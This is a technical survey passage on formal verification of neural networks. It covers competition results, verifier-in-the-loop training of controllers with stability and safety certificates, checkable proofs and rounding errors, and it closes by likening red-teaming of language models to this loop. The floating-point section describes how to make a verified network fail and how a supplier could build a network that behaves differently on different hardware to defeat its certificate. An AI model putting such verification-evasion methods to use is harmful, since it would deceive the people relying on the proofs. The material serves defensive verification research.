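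| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks are no longer a hard test. The first checks of their properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, and the winner often took about two seconds per problem. Developers built one of the three, the runner-up Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool.

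The winner solved 94% of the problems in the main track, but almost a third of those problems came from the tiny sentence classifiers. Of the 209 problems it didn't solve correctly, 190 came from five groups, all image classifiers. Four of these groups are in the table. The fifth used classifiers from certified training, and the winner left 22 of its 60 problems unsolved. For several of the five groups, the submitters had removed problems that a quick method could prove, so the failure rate on ordinary test images would be lower.

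The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which should leave most ReLUs stable. But only the winner and Vibecheck proved any properties of the smallest network, which combines a controller, a Lyapunov function and a model of the drone.

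Another group of problems tests the effect of unstable ReLUs directly, using a tool called Relusplitter that adds them to a network without changing the function it computes. The two best verifiers solved all 120 problems, but the simple baseline, *SuperSimple*, solved only 52. A developer who can choose between networks with similar behaviour should therefore prefer the one with fewer unstable ReLUs.

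The type of network also affects how many properties tools can prove. The traffic-sign networks use an activation function that jumps between −1 and 1, and no tool proved any property for them. On the image transformers, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. ACT's result needs independent confirmation, because the transformer group contains hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

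### How this compares with repaired networks and language models

Most networks in published loops are at the lower end of this range. Wei and colleagues' four-layer database index has about 50,000 weights, nearly four times as many as an aircraft network. The drone network in the table comes from CT-BaB. The competition also included networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights that serve as safety certificates for control systems, some before fine-tuning and some after. The winner solved all 12 of those problems.

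A network retrained with a verifier in the loop has to be smaller than the largest one the verifier can check once, because the loop repeats the check every round. The properties being checked also often cover wide ranges of inputs, which leave many more ReLUs unstable than a small change to one image does. Verifying a few narrow properties may be feasible for image classifiers with millions of weights, but verifying thousands of properties every round would take a great deal of computation.

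Language models are much further from what verifiers can handle. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16 and about 13 million times as many as an aircraft network. Language models are also transformers, the type of network on which the competition's winner left the most problems unsolved. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and the submitters had simplified them to make verification possible.

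The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition came to verifying language. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses 30 numbers to decide things like whether someone is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks this small network on a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and many rewordings of it. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

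## How well does the loop work for neural controllers and their stability proofs?

The loop works well for small systems. It has produced controllers that provably bring a simulated pendulum or drone back to rest, but the final verification can take hours. Researchers have reduced this time by training on certified bounds instead of single counterexamples and by building a faster verifier for this kind of proof.

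### What the verifier has to prove

A controller reads a machine's state and chooses an action. The state is a list of numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and the action might be a motor's torque. Developers want to know that the machine will always return to its resting point. Simulation can't prove this, because a path can go on forever.

A Lyapunov function $V$ is an energy-like function that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers $V$ by at least a fixed fraction, $V$ shrinks towards zero and the machine must approach rest, so a proof only needs to consider one step at a time. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the machine returns to rest. A proof usually covers only the part of this region that lies in a box $B$ and where $V$ is below a threshold $\rho$.

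Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, verify the following condition for every state $x_t$ in $B$:

$$V(x_t) < \rho \;\Rightarrow\; V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) \;\text{ and }\; x_{t+1} \in B$$

Here $\kappa$ is the smallest fraction by which $V$ must fall. The last part of the condition keeps the machine inside the box. Since $V$ has fallen, it is still below $\rho$ at the next state, so the condition also applies to the step after that.

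The one-variable system $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u$ shows how this works. Without control, the state grows by half in every step. The controller chooses $u = -x$, limited to the motor's range of −1 to 1. A network with two ReLUs computes this exactly: $u = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x+1) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$. Let $V = |x|$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, and let the box run from −2 to 2.

Up to $x = 1$, each step halves the state. Above 1, the next state is $1.5x - 1$, which is closer to rest only if $x$ is below 2. The true region of attraction therefore runs from −2 to 2, excluding the end points. But the condition requires $1.5x - 1 \le 0.9x$, which holds only up to $x = 5/3$, so the region that can be proved with this $V$ is smaller. If the developers set $\rho$ to 2, then $x = 1.8$ is a counterexample, because the system moves to 1.7 but the condition requires $V$ to fall to 1.62 or less.

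The motor is already at its limit there, so a different controller wouldn't help. Developers train $V$ as well as the controller because a $V$ that rises more steeply near 2 would help. The verifier treats the controller, the equations of motion and $V$ as one large function, with the box as its input set.

This condition applies only where $V$ is less than $\rho$, so training on it alone can satisfy it by making $V$ large almost everywhere, which shrinks the proven region to almost nothing. The loss therefore needs another term that rewards a large region.

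A barrier certificate proves safety instead of stability. It is a function that is positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. Along any path from a starting state to an unsafe one, the function would have to rise through zero, which the last condition rules out. For example, if $x$ changes at the rate $-x$, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe from 3 to 4, then $x - 2$ is a barrier certificate.

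### The loop with solvers and with attacks

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces CEGIS, the loop between a learner and a verifier, to a 2006 paper on program synthesis. *Neural Lyapunov Control* by Chang and colleagues (2019) describes an early version for neural controllers. The learner trains the networks on a sample of states, with a penalty for each condition that fails, and adds to the sample every failing state that the verifier finds.

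Chang and colleagues used an SMT solver as the verifier. This program looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas, which can include non-linear ones. FOSSIL, a tool that Abate and colleagues released in 2021, also uses an SMT solver. The tool searches for Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and similar proofs, and Abate notes that it can also train controllers.

SMT solvers become slow as systems grow, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the solvers' limited use of graphics processors. Later loops therefore search for counterexamples with PGD and run a verifier only at the end, for the proof, as *SpecRepair* does. Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) developed the best of these loops before CT-BaB. On their hardest system, a simulated drone, training took 7.5 minutes and verification took 8.9 hours.

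Shi and colleagues blame the training method for this imbalance. The verifier needs tight bounds over whole regions, but PGD training only removes violations at single states.

### CT-BaB: training on the verifier's bounds

CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, divides the box into regions and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{regions}} \Big[\max(0,\, \bar g + \epsilon) + \lambda \max(0,\, g_A + \epsilon)\Big] + L_{\text{size}}.$$

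For each of the $n$ regions, $\bar g$ is a certified bound on the worst violation and $g_A$ is the violation that PGD finds. The margin $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The last term penalises high values of $V$ when too few random states fall below the threshold $\rho$. Lujie Yang and colleagues instead used a classical controller to help choose states that the region should contain.

Shi and colleagues included the PGD term to remove most real counterexamples early in training. The term probably matters little, because its weight $\lambda$ is also 0.0001. The certified bound is never below the violation that PGD finds, so the certified-bound term dominates wherever the PGD term is active.

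CT-BaB starts training with between 12,000 and 58,000 regions. After each epoch (one pass through all the regions), it cuts every unproved region in half. It tries the cut along each state variable and keeps the one with the lowest loss. ART, described earlier, cuts only a fixed number of the worst regions and uses a gradient to choose the direction of each cut.

Cutting only the unproved regions saves a lot of work. In the one-number system, consider the states from 1 to 1.5. There $V(x_{t+1})$ is at most 1.25 and $0.9V(x_t)$ is at least 0.9, so interval bounds allow a violation of 0.35, although no state violates the condition. Cutting at 1.25 proves the lower half. Two more cuts, at 1.375 and 1.4375, prove the rest. This makes four regions, whereas cutting everything to the smallest size would make eight. (The linear bounds in CT-BaB would prove this example without any cuts.)

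A region that was proved can later fail verification, because every training step changes the weights. CT-BaB keeps all regions in the training set and recomputes their bounds, so it detects the failure and splits the region again. If the only cause is a loose bound, splitting may be enough to fix it. A real counterexample remains until further training removes it.

Unlike ART, CT-BaB doesn't have to prove every region during training, and up to 6% of regions were still unproved when training ended. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the whole box, starting from the regions that training produced and splitting them further where necessary.

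### How much CT-BaB improved on the loop

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the loop of Lujie Yang and colleagues, using networks of the same design. The largest system is a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. A controller with state feedback knows the drone's exact state. One with output feedback gets only four distance readings and has to estimate the state, so the verifier must also cover the possible estimation errors.

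| System | State numbers | Verification, CEGIS | Verification, CT-BaB | Total with training, CEGIS | Total with training, CT-BaB | Increase in proven region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 2.1 times |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min | 2.0 times |
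| Quadrotor, state feedback | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h | 16 times |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h | 164 times |

CT-BaB verified faster on every system and proved a larger region, but its training took longer on the last three systems in the table. With training time included, CT-BaB was slower than the ordinary loop on the output-feedback pendulum and the state-feedback quadrotor, and faster on the other three. It saved the most time on the hardest system, where the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours.

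The region sizes are volumes, which exaggerate the improvement when the state has many dimensions. If a region grew equally in all directions, 16 times the volume in six dimensions would make it about 1.6 times as wide, and 164 times the volume in eight dimensions would make it about 1.9 times as wide. The latter is still useful, since the drone could start almost twice as far from rest in every dimension.

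The regions saved from training also account for part of the speed-up. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box, verifying the state-feedback quadrotor took 144 seconds rather than 49, which is still far below 1.1 hours. Verification of the output-feedback quadrotor had not finished after 12 hours. The ordinary loop's network took 8.9 hours under the same conditions, but for a much smaller region. Shi and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on regions of equal size, so it is unclear how much easier the network itself is to verify in this case.

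### Hyperlyve: back to single counterexamples

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) returned to training on points and made the verifier faster instead. It searches for a Lyapunov function $V$ for a system whose controller is already fixed. Time is continuous, so $V$ has to fall at every moment rather than at every step.

Hyperlyve relies on $V$ being a ReLU network, which is linear within each of many flat-sided regions. Checking the corners of every region is enough to prove that $V$ is positive. The slope of $V$ is constant within a region, so whether $V$ falls there depends only on the equations of motion. The tool checks this by branch and bound. Other verifiers have to bound $V$ and the equations of motion together, which loosens their bounds.

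Different processors can work on different regions at the same time. Hyperlyve listed all 39,835 linear regions of one aircraft network in 8 seconds, while two earlier tools needed about 6 and 20 minutes. Faster listing could also help exact repair methods for such networks, which depend on the same regions.

The verifier returns a counterexample from every region where a candidate fails. If a counterexample violates the second condition, that $V$ must decrease, the loop moves it to the worst violation nearby before training on it. The loss is slightly positive even for states that barely satisfy the conditions, so training pushes $V$ to satisfy them with a margin.

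The table compares the time taken to find and verify a Lyapunov function with FOSSIL's time. The epidemic model tracks the share of infected people in each of several connected places.

| System | State numbers | FOSSIL | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, small box | 2 | 11.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Polynomial system, large box | 2 | over 1 h | 19 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 11 s |
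| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 h | 43 s |
| Epidemic, 3 places | 3 | 2.6 s | 7.0 s |
| Epidemic, 4 places | 4 | 3.1 s | 6.3 s |
| Epidemic, 5 places | 5 | 112 s | 10.3 s |
| Epidemic, 7 places | 7 | 642 s (4 of 5 runs succeeded) | 13 s |
| Epidemic, 10 places | 10 | over 1 h | 77 s |

FOSSIL was faster than Hyperlyve only on the two smallest epidemic models. Hyperlyve was also the only one of four tools to find a proof for a two-joint robot arm, although it took longer on the arm than on any other system.

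Yarbrough and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in the 2026 verification competition, on some of the same candidates. For an early Lorenz candidate, all three verifiers found a counterexample in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve went on to find 221 within 12 seconds. A late robot-arm candidate still failed in only one region. Hyperlyve found the counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck did not find it within an hour. A fast verifier therefore helps most near the end of the loop, when counterexamples are rare.

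The proofs have two gaps. The first is the area around the resting point where every state variable is within 0.000001 of its resting value. The proofs leave this area out because rounding errors make the condition impossible to check there. FOSSIL leaves out an area about 100 times as wide, and some other tools leave out more.

The second gap is more serious. Yarbrough and colleagues say that their proof covers every starting state in the box, but their conditions don't keep the machine inside it. In the polynomial system, $x_1$ changes at the rate $-x_1 + x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ at the rate $-x_2$. At the corner $(10, 10)$ of the small box, $x_1$ grows at a rate of 90, so the path immediately leaves the box for an area where nobody has checked $V$. Other researchers had already proved that this system returns to rest from everywhere, but the Lyapunov function alone guarantees a return only from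 states where $V$ is lower than it is anywhere on the edge of the box. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the next state to be in $B$.

### Barrier certificates without a loop

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, May 2026) removes the separate verifier. Its loss adds up certified bounds on violations of the three barrier conditions. As in ART, a loss of zero is a proof, in this case that all three conditions hold.

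Two of the conditions concern fixed sets of states, so the method can bound the network's output on them directly. The third concerns the states where the function is zero, which change whenever the weights do. So in every training step, the method divides the state space into pieces, discards those that provably contain no zero, and bounds the function's rate of change on the rest.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained from ten random starts on each of 13 systems, which had two to nine state variables and no learned controllers. Set-based training succeeded every time on all 13. FOSSIL succeeded every time on ten, and in 70%, 80% and 90% of the runs on the other three. PRoTECT, which calculates polynomial certificates without a neural network, succeeded every time on six systems, and SynNBC, a CEGIS tool like FOSSIL, did so on five. PRoTECT and SynNBC support only polynomial equations.

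FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13 systems in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' results, although they call it consistently slower. On one of those four, it took 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for set-based training. Set-based training had its clearest advantage on a linear system with eight state variables, where it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and failed twice. On seven of the 13 systems, FOSSIL's first candidate usually passed, so these systems hardly test whether counterexamples are a good way to train.

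The perfect success rate also depended on choosing suitable settings for each system. With other network shapes or less careful division of the state space, success rates on three of the systems ranged from 0% to 100%. Larger networks sometimes did worse. On a linear system with four state variables, a function without hidden layers always succeeded, while the deepest network succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs.

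Eight of the 13 certificates in the main test had no hidden layers, including those for every system with more than three state numbers. Such a certificate is a weighted sum of the state numbers plus a constant, so its slope is the same everywhere, which makes the bounds much easier to compute. The results therefore don't show that set-based training can produce deep certificates for systems with many state numbers.

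### Why bounds helped here but not on the database index

A penalty on certified bounds worked better than labelled counterexamples for controllers, but worse for Wei and colleagues' large database index. Several differences between the tasks could explain this.

No one knows the right value of $V$ at a given state, whereas the index has a known correct answer for every key. The condition only compares $V$ before and after a step, so training can satisfy it by changing $V$ at either state or by changing the controller. The loop for controllers therefore has to use a penalty, and the choice is whether to penalise points or regions.

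The controllers are also much smaller. The quadrotor's controller has one hidden layer of eight neurons, and its $V$ is a quadratic function rather than a neural network. The index network was deeper and much wider, so the bounds on it were probably much looser.

On the quadrotor, the ordinary loop spent almost all its time in the final verification, so longer training is worthwhile there if it makes verification faster. Hyperlyve suggests that a better verifier could achieve the same result with training on points, but no one has compared it directly with CT-BaB. The two tools solve somewhat different problems, because Hyperlyve needs a finished controller. No one has applied CT-BaB's region-splitting method to the database index either.

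### How far the proofs reach

All of these systems have at most ten state variables, which Shi and colleagues call a limitation of their work and of earlier research. CT-BaB ended training with about 69,000 regions for the simplest pendulum and 29 million for the state-feedback quadrotor. α,β-CROWN processed another 2.7 billion regions to verify the output-feedback quadrotor.

The proven region also covers less of the box as the number of dimensions grows. It fills 88% of the box for the pendulum, but only about 1% for the quadrotor with state feedback and 0.1% with output feedback, although the training target was at least 10% in both quadrotor cases. Part of this decline is geometric, because a quadratic $V$ gives an ellipsoidal region, and the largest ellipsoid that fits in a box fills only 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

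A drone that moves in three dimensions has twelve state variables: its position and orientation, and the rate at which each changes. Halving the width of every region along every state variable would multiply the number of regions by 4,096, compared with 64 for the state-feedback quadrotor. A controller that works directly from camera images has thousands of inputs. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on whether ReLUs are on or off instead of splitting the inputs, but they have not yet tried this in training.

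## Does the final model carry a proof?

The final model carries a proof only if a sound method has checked its exact weights and ruled out every violation. Loops can end in several ways, and not all of them prove something:

| How the loop ended | What this establishes |
|---|---|
| A sound verifier certified the final weights | No counterexample exists in the input sets of the properties |
| The certified training loss reached zero on every region, as in ART | The same, if the bounds are sound and the regions cover the whole input set |
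| The verifier ran out of time | Nothing about the cases it had not finished |
| An attack found no counterexample | Only that this search failed |

If the verifier times out while splitting input ranges, each part it finished still has its own proof. Developers could use the network only on the proven parts and rely on a simpler system elsewhere.

### Only the last check counts

Since the guarantee comes entirely from the final check, a network that fails it has no proof, however many repairs it has been through.

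The proof also covers only the weights that the verifier checked. Developers often change a network after training, for example by fine-tuning it on new data, pruning it (removing small weights to save computation) or quantising it (storing the weights with fewer digits). Any of these changes voids the proof, even if the change is small.

The repaired straight line, $y = 0.7x + 0.1$, shows why. It satisfies the limit of 1.5 for $x$ from 0 to 2. Quantising its weights to the nearest eighth gives $y = 0.75x + 0.125$, which reaches 1.625 at $x = 2$ and breaks the limit. Pruning the small weight 0.1 instead gives $y = 0.7x$, which never exceeds 1.4 over the same range. The pruned line satisfies the limit, but the old proof doesn't show that, so it needs a new check too. It is safest to finish all such changes first and then verify the file that will run on the machine.

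### Proofs that a second program can check

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they can contain bugs. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm than a counterexample, so some verifiers output a proof that a second, much simpler program can check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou's proof is a tree of case splits. Each branch ends in a short calculation showing that the case contains no counterexample.

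For example, take the network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ from −1 to 1, and the property that $y$ is at most 1.2. Call the outputs of the two ReLUs $f_1$ and $f_2$. A counterexample would need $y > 1.2$, and there are two cases:

- **The first ReLU is on.** Then $x$ is at least 0 and $f_1 = x$. Since $-x$ is at most 0, the second ReLU is off and $f_2 = 0$. Adding the equations $y - f_1 - f_2 = 0$ and $f_1 - x = 0$ gives $y - f_2 - x = 0$. But $y$ is above 1.2 and $x$ is at most 1, so the left side is above 0.2, which is a contradiction.
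- **The first ReLU is off.** Then $f_1 = 0$. Since $-x$ is at most 1, so is $f_2$. The left side of $y - f_1 - f_2 = 0$ is again above 0.2.

The proof lists the split, the limits on $f_2$ (called lemmas) and the number by which to multiply each equation before adding them. These multipliers are 1 and 1 in the first case and 1 and 0 in the second. A theorem called the Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and repeats the additions, without having to search for anything.

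Real proofs are far longer. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured proof length by counting lists of multipliers, with one list for each lemma and each finished case. They also shortened the proofs in two steps. The first removes lemmas that no later calculation uses. The second looks for contradictions that would still hold with fewer lemmas. In the example, the left side is above zero by 0.2, so the calculation could omit a lemma that contributes less than 0.2.

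| Networks | Lists per proof, before and after | Verification time, before and after | Checking time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 7.8 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 s → 93 s | 14 s → 2.6 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 s → 14.9 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
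| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 s → 0.58 s | 0.32 s → 0.11 s |

These are averages over the problems that every version of the tool solved. On the digits, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Each list can have as many numbers as the network has equations. An aircraft network has about 600 equations, so the average aircraft proof could contain up to 180 million numbers.

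Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes while recording the proof on 57 of 180 aircraft problems, and reached the five-hour time limit on another 29. Removing unused lemmas along the way, without the second step, eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107. The best tools in the 2026 competition handle such networks in seconds, but most verifiers produce no proof that another program can check.

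A retraining loop needs a written proof only for the final network, so it can use a fast verifier in every round and then run a proof-producing one on the network that passes.

### What a checked proof leaves out

The checker can also have faults. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker rounds its calculations, as the verifier does. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a separate checker in Imandra, a system in which programmers can also prove their code correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Users then have to trust this small checker instead of all of Marabou.

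The proof does not cover every step. In the 2022 version, Marabou simplified each problem before it started recording the proof, so the checker could not detect a mistake in the simplification. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production also works with only some of the tool's features.

One missing feature is abstraction, in which a verifier replaces the network with a smaller approximation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part proof for abstraction. The first part shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the second shows that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output the original can produce. Together they prove that the original also satisfies the property.

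In their example, the value of one neuron always lies between 0.09 and 0.11, and the next layer multiplies it by −5, so its contribution is between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstraction deletes the neuron and adds this range to the next layer's constant. To check the step, a program only has to confirm the neuron's limits and redo the multiplication.

Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs because the abstract network has fewer neurons. They had worked out the rules but not yet implemented them, so there are no proof sizes or checking times to compare with Marabou's. If the abstraction is too coarse, the tool has to refine it and try again, which would reduce the savings.

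### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ but not the next whole number, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ leaves it unchanged.

The function $y = (x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ should be at least 0.5 for $x$ from 0.6 to 1. In real arithmetic, $y$ equals $x$, so this property holds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the first addition always rounds to $2^{24}$, so $y$ is 0 and every input is a counterexample. Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but they perform thousands or millions of operations, and small rounding errors add up.

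Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can invalidate a verifier's claims about ordinary trained networks. They used two image classifiers, one for digits and one for photographs, and the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For each image, they did the following:

1. Take an image that the verifier has certified as robust to small changes, and darken it until the verifier can only just certify it.
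2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that comes closest to altering the answer.
3. Make tiny random adjustments to the changed image, within the allowed range, until the network's answer is wrong when it runs on a real computer.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on five versions of the software that runs the network, 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a wrong answer that the verifier had ruled out. The search succeeded on 25 of the 32 photographs with the version that used Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds less accurately, and on between 6 and 16 with each of the other four.

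Such failures should be rare for randomly chosen images, since Jia and Rinard looked for images that the verifier could only barely certify. But a repair loop can also produce a network that the verifier only barely certifies, as in the straight-line example.

Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, the obvious remedy, guarantees nothing unless someone proves that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. In the hardest case where their search succeeded, the correct answer led by 0.00032 before the random adjustments. This lead is larger than the 0.0001 margin that Boetius and colleagues used in their repairs, although the networks and their scales were different.

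Loose bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against attack. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so the attack had no certificate to disprove. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN issue a false certificate by designing the network themselves. This is a concern for anyone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it passed verification.

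### The order of additions

Some verifiers account for rounding by always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Slides by Continental (2026), a car-parts company, show that even this can fail if the deployed network adds numbers in a different order. In 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 binary digits of precision, the same three numbers give:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Range with careful rounding |
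|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 4$ |
| $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ | $2^{53} + 2$ | exactly $2^{53} + 2$ |

A verifier that uses the second order calculates the sum as exactly $2^{53} + 2$. A machine that uses the first order gets $2^{53}$, which is outside the proven range. Ordinary processors and graphics processors can use different orders, and someone could design a network that detects which order is used and behaves differently depending on the result. Researchers at Continental presented these results at a machine-learning conference in 2025 and have since built two verifiers whose bounds allow for changes in the order.

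The problem affects current tools too. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which rounding led several leading verifiers to unsound results. The organisers of the 2026 competition fixed the version of the software that evaluates counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that although this makes the results repeatable, a borderline counterexample might no longer count as one on another machine.

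Verifying the program code that runs the network would avoid the mismatch, but general-purpose software verifiers are not ready for this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several of them on 912 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Most attempts ended without an answer, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. One tool, CBMC, returned 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones.

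A more promising approach is to choose weights that cause no rounding. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. Most of the weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. If the inputs and weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each neuron's sum add up to at most $2^{24}$, then 32-bit arithmetic gives the exact sum regardless of the order in which the terms are added. Running the network on every possible input is then a proof. For a network that performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, running all 327,680 inputs took 4.5 seconds.

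Retrained networks usually have weights with many digits, so this method doesn't apply to them directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a formula for an upper bound on the total rounding error, computed layer by layer. If a network satisfies its property by a margin larger than this bound, the property also holds on the real machine. Jia and Rinard ask for this kind of proven margin. Both methods assume standard 32-bit arithmetic. Neither is valid with lower-precision settings or Winograd convolution, so the guarantee has to specify how the network will run as well as its weights.

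### When the verifier itself is wrong

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), an early version of the planted-counterexample study described above, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

Running two verifiers is a simple safeguard. *DelBugV* (2023) explains how to settle a disagreement by running the network on the counterexample that one of them reports. If the network fails there, the verifier that claimed a proof is wrong, and otherwise the other one is. This doesn't help when both verifiers make the same mistake, which is more likely if they share code.

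The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. But the organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample.

ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, uses a newer check for errors inside the verifier's calculation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values inside the network stay within the verifier's bounds. In the radar network, for example, the correct range for $p_2$ is −2.5 to 4.5. If a bug lowered the upper limit to 4, running the network at $v = 5$ and $t = 0.5$ would expose it, because $p_2$ is 4.5 there. This check can reveal a bug even when the final verdict is right, and it doesn't require a known counterexample.

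However, the check is itself a kind of attack, so it can't prove that a verifier has no errors. ACT still gave some wrong answers in the competition. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) instead proves that a verifier's rules for computing bounds are correct. That would rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but not in the code that implements the rules. A proof that an independent program can check covers both kinds of error, at least for the problem in question.

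### Does the property describe what the developers want?

A correct proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Experts later judged violations of the aircraft property $\phi_2$ acceptable. Image classifiers have a similar problem. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that an expert may not consider a counterexample to a robustness property a mistake. Retraining on such cases may reduce accuracy to fix something harmless.

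A more common problem is that the property covers too little. Robustness properties usually concern small changes to particular test images. In the digit experiments by Boetius and colleagues, each of the 784 pixels could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images allowed around one test image therefore fill at most $0.06^{784}$, or about $10^{-958}$, of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so this fraction makes the problem look worse than it is. But a newly written digit will almost never be within 0.03 of a test image in every pixel. Proofs for 10,000 test images therefore guarantee almost nothing about the next image the network receives, although they may suggest that the network is generally less sensitive to small changes.

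Networks can also fail without warning on inputs that a proof doesn't cover. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that finds the shortest route through a map. It is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for anything longer. Another of their certified networks gives the correct weekday for every date from 1600 to 2399, but it also outputs a weekday for invalid dates.

For controllers, the proof's value also depends on how accurate the equations of motion are. Abate stresses that engineers often know these equations only partly and that disturbances can be random.

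When the disturbances are random, a proof can show that the probability of failure is below some limit instead of ruling failure out. Abate describes certificates called supermartingales, whose value must not rise on average from one step to the next. Suppose such a certificate is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%, because a higher chance would push the average above its starting value. The verifier still has to prove for every state that the value does not rise on average, and the 1% limit holds only if the assumed probabilities are right.

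Narrow proofs are useful because they completely rule out a defined class of failures. Apart from the rounding problems above, an aircraft network that satisfies $\phi_2$ will never rate staying on course as the worst option in the encounters the property covers, a guarantee that no number of simulations could provide.

A narrow proof is most useful when software can check whether it covers a given input. For $\phi_2$, the software would compare the distance and two speeds with fixed limits. For the weekday network, it would reject invalid dates and dates outside the certified years. The system can then use the network only where the proof holds and handle other inputs another way. A similar filter for robustness around test images would be easy to build, but it would reject nearly every new image.

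## How does the loop work for language models, where attacks replace the verifier?

For language models, developers run the same cycle of searching, retraining and searching again, but they use attacks at every stage, including the last. The cycle has made several models much harder to misuse. It never ends in a proof, though, and a person or another model has to judge which answers count as failures.

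### The same loop with different parts

| Small network with a verifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Input set | Any text or image that users, documents or websites can put in front of the model |
| Property | A rule in the developer's policy, such as giving no help with malware |
| Satisfaction function | A score from a human judge or a judge model |
| Counterexample | A prompt or conversation that draws a forbidden answer |
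| Verifier | A red team of people or attack models |
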